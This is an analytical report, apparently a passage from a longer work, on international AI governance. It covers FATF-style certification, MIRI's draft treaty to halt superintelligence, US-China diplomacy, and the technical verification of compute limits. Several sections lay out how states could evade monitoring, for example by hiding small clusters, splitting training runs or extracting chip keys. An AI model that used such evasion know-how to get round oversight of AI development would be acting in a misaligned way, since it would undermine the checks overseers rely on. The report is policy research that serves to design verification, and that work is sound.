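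Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 governments created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. Assessors from other countries visit each state and judge its laws and regulators, but they do not investigate individual banks for violations. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a grey list and the worst on a blacklist, and requires members to apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries.

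Banks do most of the punishing of listed countries. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business in blacklisted countries. The International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

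Governments change their laws more readily than their practice. The FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76 percent of countries had adequately put its standards into law, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, but that many still struggled to enforce them. This is a problem for Trager's claim that the body he proposes could easily verify adoption. He notes that it could read American laws to learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents, without sending inspectors to California, but the laws would not show whether the companies obeyed them.

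Trager proposes that the companies that rent out compute watch for violations and report them, as banks report suspicious payments. Some of the largest of these companies, such as Google, also build their own AI models, so they would be reporting on themselves. According to a Bulgarian summary of his article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, members could later set up a global register of compute, and the United States and China would have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. Neither country would be exempt from the standards, but each could presumably block its own listing.

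The FATF also decides by consensus, which has protected Russia, a large member. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukraine then pressed for Russia to be blacklisted, but through 2024 the members did not agree.

Trager concedes that such a body could not stop a secret state programme unless it tracked chips and inspected sites. Its main advantage is speed. He thinks governments could build it within months and use it to prepare for stricter measures.

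### Halting development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit organisation, thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban the largest training runs, move most AI chips into monitored sites and prohibit research that makes AI more capable. People could keep using existing models. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is a cautious, globally monitored joint development project.

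MIRI has also published a version with different governing bodies, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| | MIRI's draft of November 2025 | Version on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | An Executive Council of the United States and China, which can add members | A conference of all members, and a 15-seat Executive Council with the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states |
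| Voting | Consensus, so each council member has a veto | A majority for most decisions, and two-thirds to appoint the Director-General or grant exemptions |
| Who checks compliance | The two powers' own inspectors and intelligence services, with a technical body to coordinate them | The staff of a new International Superintelligence Agency |
| Who sees the evidence | Both powers see everything the technical body receives | The agency withholds details of declared training runs unless it finds a violation |
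| Who pays | The council's members | All members, on a scale based on the UN's |

In both versions, the Director-General can change certain limits immediately in an emergency, but a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. States that stay out may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence only under supervision. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without being a member, as it accepts IAEA safeguards through an agreement with the United States.

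Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China a veto because neither would join without one, and because a small council can change the rules quickly. Both versions require a state to open a suspected site to a challenge inspection within 24 hours of the council's decision, limit these inspections to 20 a year in each country, and let both the accusing and accused states approve the inspectors. But in the November draft the council must agree unanimously, so either country could block any inspection of an undeclared site on its own territory.

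The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members object. Suppose that each council member apart from the accuser and the accused decides independently, with the same chance of supporting an inspection:

| Rule | What an inspection needs | Goes ahead if support is 50% likely | Goes ahead if support is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
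| November draft, United States or China accused | Both powers agree | Never | Never |
| November draft, one other state accuses another | Both powers agree | 25% | 9% |
| Website version, accuser and accused on the council | 8 of 15 vote for it | 50% | 6% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Fewer than 31 of 41 object | Over 99% | 87% |

Governments do not decide independently, but the gap is large enough that a drafter who wanted inspections to happen would copy the chemical weapons rule. Under the November draft, the two powers would have to rely on their spies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. These sources can be more effective than they sound, since defectors revealed much of the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes.

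### Sanctions and last-resort measures

The website version describes what happens to a suspected violator:

1. A member that suspects another notifies it. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council and ask for a challenge inspection.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

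Protective Actions include sabotage through cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and must not serve as a pretext for taking territory. But a member needs only "credible evidence" that someone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, and it does not need the council's permission to act. Others could complain of misuse afterwards.

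The legal basis for these strikes is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Israel also claimed self-defence for its 1981 strike on Osirak, which the Security Council condemned. States that join the treaty could consent in advance to some measures against themselves, but states outside it would not have consented to any.

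A strike might also come too late. A trained AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy in seconds, so destroying a data centre would not destroy an existing model. Bombing would work better while a model was still in training, if the attacker knew where all the project's chips were.

### The case against international limits

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, gives three reasons to doubt that states could limit AI development by treaty. The first is that compliance would be hard to verify. He argues that the IAEA can work because bomb programmes need large plants and rare materials, which leave traces. A data centre that trains a language model, however, differs little from one that forecasts the weather, and anyone with "a credit card and a cloud account" can start.

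On the last point, about small projects, Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training, which produces the most capable models, takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a few suppliers. This part of the dispute depends on whether inspectors could find and monitor those chips, and on how long frontier training will need so many.

Koonin also objects that states break agreements that require large sacrifices, as they have with climate treaties, and that AI brings military power as well as wealth. He argues that democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states would treat compliance as optional. The Montreal Protocol is a partial counterexample, but its members had substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, and there is no substitute for superintelligence.

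Koonin also argues that restraint would be politically unsustainable because AI's benefits would lead doctors, farmers and teachers, not just weapons scientists, to oppose it. MIRI's draft partly answers this objection by allowing exemptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but a halt lasting decades would still give up any benefits more capable models could have brought. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they think the alternative is worse. The historian Niall Ferguson, also at Hoover, shares their alarm but not their plan. In Koonin's summary, he wants a rapid move to détente between the United States and China, built on AI arms control.

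Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will hold the United States to a treaty. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains from anything that slows the leader. They also argue that AI has nothing for inspectors to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email.

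The historical comparison supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but destroyed its missiles under the INF Treaty, which did. Germany is a better precedent for their view, because it evaded inspectors who were in the country. Dodge and Hochberg also undercut their claim that there is nothing to inspect when they list the industrial chokepoints that could hold back an adversary's AI, such as the machines that make chips. Inspectors could count those machines. (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that contains this argument, and that its ideas came out of one author's conversation with the model.)

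Critics also expect China to overtake the United States if the Americans slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work through methods such as distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from, and the gap might not shrink. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and argue that the contest with China is neither a race nor worth running.

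ChinaTalk's argument works for a slowdown but not for a full stop. If American companies stopped for good, Chinese ones would eventually pass them, even if they worked slowly on their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up during an American pause, and therefore want China in the agreement from the start.

According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a conditional pause fails for lack of trust because Washington could not confirm that Beijing was keeping to it. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and brakes that others could enforce. Each side would still need evidence that the other was also holding back, which MIRI tries to provide by letting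 the two powers inspect each other.

### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Wagman also thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI. In a 2026 Fortune article, she points out that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and tests that others could verify, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. Like Trager, she prefers the FATF as a model.

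Private ownership is probably a smaller obstacle than she suggests. The OPCW routinely inspects privately owned chemical plants, and governments can compel companies. In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

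Money laundering continues despite the FATF, and the world can tolerate that. A certification system for AI that worked as well as the FATF might greatly reduce careless development but still miss the one secret project that mattered. Finance is a good model if the danger comes from many companies with poor safety practices, but not if it comes from a single determined government.

### Judging the proposals by the historical cases

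A laboratory for frontier AI could not safely be as open as CERN, because published models would spread to everyone. It would also have to restrict its members' own research, because rival national projects would defeat its purpose. Its secrets would be as vulnerable to theft as URENCO's were, and a thief could copy a model much faster than A. Q. Khan rebuilt a centrifuge. Governments would want to keep military AI out of the project, as Euratom's founders did with nuclear weapons.

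An exclusive laboratory such as MAGIC would face the same difficulty as the 1946 plan, since the leading power would have to hand over its lead. The European Coal and Steel Community is a more hopeful precedent, but its members had industries of roughly comparable size. The United States has three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so it would give up much more than any other country under equal rules.

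Certification is the easiest of the proposals for governments to accept. It needs no treaty, and because it uses no inspectors, it avoids most of the transparency–security trade-off. Its main penalty resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which worked because the big suppliers took part. The suppliers for AI would include the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, along with Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. All of them depend on American military protection or cooperation, so they would be unlikely to stop supplying the United States if it broke the standards.

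China has less to lose, because American export controls already deny it many advanced chips. Threatening to withhold chips that it cannot buy even if it complies would not deter it. Certification would therefore appeal to China mainly if it led to an easing of those controls. American officials kept export controls out of the AI talks with China in September 2026, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

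Like the NPT, MIRI's draft relies on two rival powers to restrain everyone else. But the NPT let the two superpowers keep their weapons, while MIRI's draft would also restrict both leading powers. Both would stop at the same time and keep their existing models, which would at least avoid the argument over who disarms first.

The size of the gain from cheating is a greater problem. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, when that gain rises from 3 to 10, the share of failed attempts that the rival must detect rises from 16 to 94 percent. If the gain exceeds about 10.6, no amount of monitoring is enough. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance might well put the gain that high.

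The result reverses if leaders think superintelligence might kill everyone. Suppose a government sees a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 100. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so it has no reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of roughly 10 percent and expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger. A halt is therefore feasible only if both governments hold that belief and each is convinced the other does. Inspections can show what a rival is doing with its chips but give much weaker evidence of what its leaders believe.

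### Where governments stand

No major government has endorsed a halt, and American federal policy is mostly voluntary. According to Koonin, an executive order of June 2026 created a framework for companies to share models with government evaluators and ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. Company heads have proposed stricter rules, though mainly domestic ones. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory testing of large models, with legal power to block releases, similar to American aviation regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

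China says it wants international rules for AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg describe it as an attempt to let Beijing set the rules. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the Chinese foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, but China objects to safety being used as a pretext for technological barriers.

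In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that they reached no formal AI agreement at their Washington summit in September. The American account says they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account mentions continued dialogue and keeping AI under human control, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), which notes that the arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. In November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to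 introduce joint guardrails, according to the summary of Trager's article.

Earlier in September, two experts from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua published more specific proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two sides could not use the same term for different rules.

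These proposals would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not its development. The Straits Times' report mentions no inspection body, and neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The hotline may also be of limited use. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the balloon incident of February 2023, and Carla Freeman, an American China scholar, explains that they may need days to get the top leadership's approval to speak.

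Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent for limits on AI in nuclear command in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach in this area than elsewhere in AI or nuclear policy. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the wider official dialogue between the two countries as an exchange of methods rather than a negotiation. A CISS commentary warns that tit-for-tat restrictions, such as American limits on Chinese humanoid robots and Alibaba's ban on using Claude internally, could undermine this dialogue.

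The European Union has binding rules for AI. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 because the standards and tools for checking compliance were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models stayed in place.

Governments met in Geneva in 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that such meetings produce principles faster than institutions to apply them. LaForge and Orr want smaller powers to make access to their combined markets depend on safety testing and independent audits, which would put pressure on American and Chinese companies without waiting for their governments to act. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, and LaForge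 and Orr hope these countries will bring a common plan to the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

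## Verifying and ending an AI programme

No governments have yet agreed to limit the training of AI models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a simple hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each state must declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and must forbid undeclared ones. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

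This agreement would warn each side of what the other was building, but would not cap anything. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, thinks rivals might accept that much if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that expected a lasting monopoly would gain nothing by warning its rival.

AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters would have to keep records that reveal any tampering. A joint technical secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access where the two did not match.

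### A visible industry with mixed uses

Daley places AI training between missiles in silos, which are easy to see and serve one purpose, and the vats that grow germs for weapons, which may also make beer or vaccines. Outsiders can find a large training cluster because it holds thousands of specialised chips, draws a lot of power and needs cooling. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

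By the two properties Vaynman and Volpe used to sort technologies, the buildings are therefore fairly easy to distinguish, but the work inside them is hard to distinguish and closely integrated with the rest of the economy and the military. An inspector checking the size of a run might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are linked and how busy they are. These facts would also show how quickly the state could mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks lie.

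The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, raises an objection like Dodge and Hochberg's, calling it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. In its view the contest is over compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to counting models but a weaker one to Daley's agreement, which deals only with compute, one of the inputs the institute lists.

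### Declaring runs and chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into four parts. Inspectors must check that a declared model came from the process the state described, and that it has the properties the rules require. They must also check that known data centres are doing no unreported work, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips. As with nuclear material, the hardest part is showing that the declaration is complete.

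The MIRI draft, which would halt the development of superintelligence, goes much further than Daley's agreement but shows what a declaration might contain. Scher and colleagues set these limits:

- States prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations.
- For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the state submits the code, the data and an estimate of the operations beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
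- Runs below 10^22 need no report.
- Further training of a model that predates the agreement may not exceed 10^23.

The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) to be kept in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. States would have 120 days to gather these clusters and register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

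Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Their estimate assumes that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 1.17 million chip-days, or 11,700 chips for 100 days.

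### Counting chips

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe teams that visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to show that none are moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such visits as established but invasive. Video walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the camera remotely are somewhat less invasive.

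A newer method checks a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports an estimate that a worldwide network would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term. Scher and Thiergart point out that each chip proves its identity with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could make another device answer from the declared location.

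Neither method finds undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. So they would also track the supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines they require. Sales records could show how many chips a country ought to have.

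Accounting for chips resembles accounting for nuclear material and has the same flaw, because a small percentage of a large stock can be enough to be dangerous. If records show that a country has received chips equal to 2 million H100s and inspectors find 99 percent of them, the missing chips, equal to 20,000 H100s, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. So that countries cannot account for missing chips by saying they broke, the draft counts a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction.

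### Watching what the chips do

After inspectors locate the chips, they have to find out what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, any one of which could in principle be enough to verify compliance if states built it fully.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Some features are on sale, but versions that could resist a state need research |
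| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Research |
| Sensors outside the chip | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of it | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Usable now, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
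| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | In use now, but other states find the results hard to check |

Ansari's survey rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection are ready. Counting operations inside a chip, proving that a particular run produced a particular model and switching off unlicensed chips matter most for a treaty, but all need research. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would take four more years to spread. Governments could insist on the new designs because chip-making is concentrated in a few companies, but that may have changed by then. The ratings are Ansari's own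 judgement from published work, and classified projects may be further ahead.

Features built into chips also pose a political problem, because China would have to trust monitoring circuits in chips that foreign companies designed. Ansari thinks a state could alter a few chips in a laboratory but not thousands, so the greater danger is a back door added at the factory.

Other methods let a developer prove what it did. During training, it saves snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and inspectors repeat some of the segments between snapshots to see whether they get the same result. The arithmetic is the same as for choosing sites to visit: if 5 of 100 segments are false, inspectors must repeat 37 to have a 90 percent chance of catching one, which takes more than a third of the original computation. They also need a computer that both governments trust with the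 developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

Inspectors could then add up the confirmed work and see how much computing time is left over. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If inspectors could not account for 5 percent of that, the unexplained computing would total 3.8 × 10^24 operations. This hardly matters under a threshold of 10^26, but it is almost four times the MIRI ceiling. Stricter limits therefore require much more accurate accounts.

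A state could also split a forbidden training run into smaller ones. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have been disguised as 58 runs of 10^22. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart mainly propose restricting the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and an external one that is fast enough to send text to users but too slow to exchange the updates needed for joint training. They think this needs only small changes to existing equipment. But developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents, and one such project synchronised its machines only every 38 minutes. The restriction will therefore probably work less well each year.

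Researchers are also trying to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this at the link between the data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to touch individual chips. The method produces raw evidence about declared sites, but undeclared sites would require other methods.

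### Letting only the answer out

Each of these methods collects more information than inspectors need. Daley's central argument is that this surplus starts a cycle. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. The rival's domestic critics then demand stricter proof, which requires more access.

The nuclear test ban is a precedent for the politics of verifying an AI programme. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

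Daley calls his remedy "filterability". The equipment should separate information about compliance from everything else at the site. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, because a promise to ignore secrets is not enough. In 1988, American inspectors at Votkinsk could similarly measure a railcar's contents without entering the missile plant. For AI, a sealed device might report only whether a run had passed the threshold.

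Even that answer reveals some information. A long series of such reports could show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until it had better tools. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but concedes that nobody has shown the approach would work against a state.

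His requirement seems right, because a government that expects to lose its secrets will refuse inspections whatever their technical merits. The MIRI draft is weak on this point because its technical body passes everything it receives to both powers. Information would therefore have to be filtered at the site, before the body received it. Filtering would also cover only the channels a state has agreed to, not what satellites and spies collect.

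### Alarms and inspections

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose Uppsala data showed how rarely rival states agree to institutional inspectors, propose a new organisation with three layers of monitoring:

1. A Global AI Monitoring Network continuously collects data on power grids, chip exports, the use of cloud services and whatever companies volunteer.
2. Inspectors visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the network finds an anomaly or a member asks.
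3. An unusual pattern of computing triggers a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

The network is modelled on the 337 facilities that monitor the ban on nuclear tests. The automatic trigger is the most original part, and it addresses the reason the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections have gone unused.

An automatic trigger would also produce false alarms. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, in tests where nobody was trying to evade detection. Suppose a network monitors 1,000 data centres, two of which are breaking the rules, and classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would probably flag both violators, along with about 50 innocent sites. The MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. An automatic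 trigger would need a false-alarm rate nearer one in a thousand, or a simple first step before any inspection, such as a request for records. Nobody has published false-alarm rates for detecting training by power use.

Staffing is another difficulty, according to the Uppsala paper. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits staff to seven years, so it already loses expertise. An AI inspectorate would also have to keep revising its procedures, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

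### How a threshold wears out

A fixed limit on operations becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues assumed that the number needed falls threefold each year, a rate that Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about sixfold. The table shows how each rate affects a threshold of 10^26 operations, and how many H100s a secret project would need to match that capability in 100 days.

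| Years after the agreement | Operations needed, threefold rate | H100s | Operations needed, sixfold rate | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,700 | 10^26 | 11,700 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,900 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,950 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 325 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 430 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 54 |

At the start, the secret cluster is about the size that intelligence services can probably find. At the sixfold rate, within a year it is harder to find, and after three years it would fit in a few racks.

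Progress is sometimes much faster than these averages. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. They warn that another such jump could come with little notice.

Developers can also add capability without a large new training run. They can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, or train a small model on a large one's outputs.

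One response is to keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with fewer operations than before. This would keep the threshold current, but inspectors would have to cover ever smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for work that uses thousands of chips over several months. Today, 16 H100s need two years to match a run of 10^24 operations. At the sixfold rate, they would need four months after one year and 20 days after two.

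That is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. It would bar general work that makes training much more efficient, and work on training across scattered sites or on better AI chips. Approved training runs could use only listed techniques. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds automatic screening of what people ask AI models to do, and checks on training data for prohibited methods. It concedes that these checks work only on monitored chips, so a small secret data centre could go on improving its algorithms. Daley's agreement does not restrict research, so its threshold would need revision at least yearly.

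### Responding before someone copies the model

Detecting a violation matters most while the training run is still going. Daley observes that once a state has finished and copied the model, detecting the run still provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

A run of 10^26 operations takes 100 days on 11,700 H100s and ten days on 117,000. The draft's deadlines, five days for an explanation and 24 hours to open a suspected site, are short by arms control standards. They would be fast enough for a small hidden cluster, but most of a ten-day run at a large declared one could be finished before they expire. Large sites therefore need continuous monitoring, or approval before a run starts. Inspectors can already approve runs and stay on site permanently, but this would involve the intrusion Daley worries about.

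Daley suggests that penalties for violations start with closer inspection or suspended market access, which the two governments would agree on in advance. Engineers have proposed faster penalties that act through the chips. In one design, a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed if its licence expires without renewal. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters. These designs are still at the research stage, and Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets chip-producing countries turn off everyone else's computers.

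### What termination would mean

When an AI programme ends, inspectors can watch crews destroy its chips, sign a certificate and forbid the sale of salvaged parts, much as they did with missiles.

The MIRI draft does not require states to dismantle their AI chips, because people want to keep using existing AI services. It leaves the chips running under supervision, which in the terms of earlier agreements is closer to a freeze, so the breakout time is short. A state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, the same time an American official said in 2023 that Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

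A strict withdrawal rule is meant to make up some of the difference. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. This would prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT if the state obeyed, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to obey.

Destroying model weights would be harder to verify, because inspectors could watch a company wipe its servers but could not show that nobody had kept a copy. In South Africa, inspectors could check whether the uranium produced matched the uranium accounted for, but copying a file leaves no such discrepancy. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, which makes theft over a network somewhat easier to notice, but they still fit on a few hard drives. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published.

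The draft leaves old models in circulation and limits only how much anyone may retrain them. The limit is fairly loose, and ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, would remain legal. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the operations used in the original training, or less than 10^23 for a model that took 10^25.

Experts would still know the methods after a programme ended, as they did in Germany after 1919. AI experts are easier to identify than Soviet weapons scientists were, because many publish papers under their own names. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Paying all 5,000 to do other work would cost between $2.5 billion and $15 billion a year, at the salaries quoted in the Uppsala paper.

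A halted AI programme would therefore never be as completely ended as Libya's, because the state would keep its weights and experts and could resume from its best saved model. How much that matters depends on how capable the model already is. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous or can do much of AI research itself, because after that inspectors would have to control every use of the model as well as the training of new ones. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously fit either description, but warned that monitoring would become harder the longer AI advanced before a halt.

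### Signs of a restart

| Sign | Who might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from the register | Inspectors, chip suppliers | Smuggling for profit, poor records |
| Heat or heavy power use at an unlisted site | Satellites, grid operators | Weather forecasting or other large computing jobs |
| Faster links between chips that only run finished models | Inspectors, network taps | An upgrade to a permitted service |
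| A declared model that performs better than its operations would explain | Testers | Better prompting |
| Known researchers leaving public work at the same time | Interviewers, intelligence services | A new company doing permitted work |
| Orders for AI memory chips or chip-making machines through new intermediaries | Suppliers, customs officers | Demand for other electronics |

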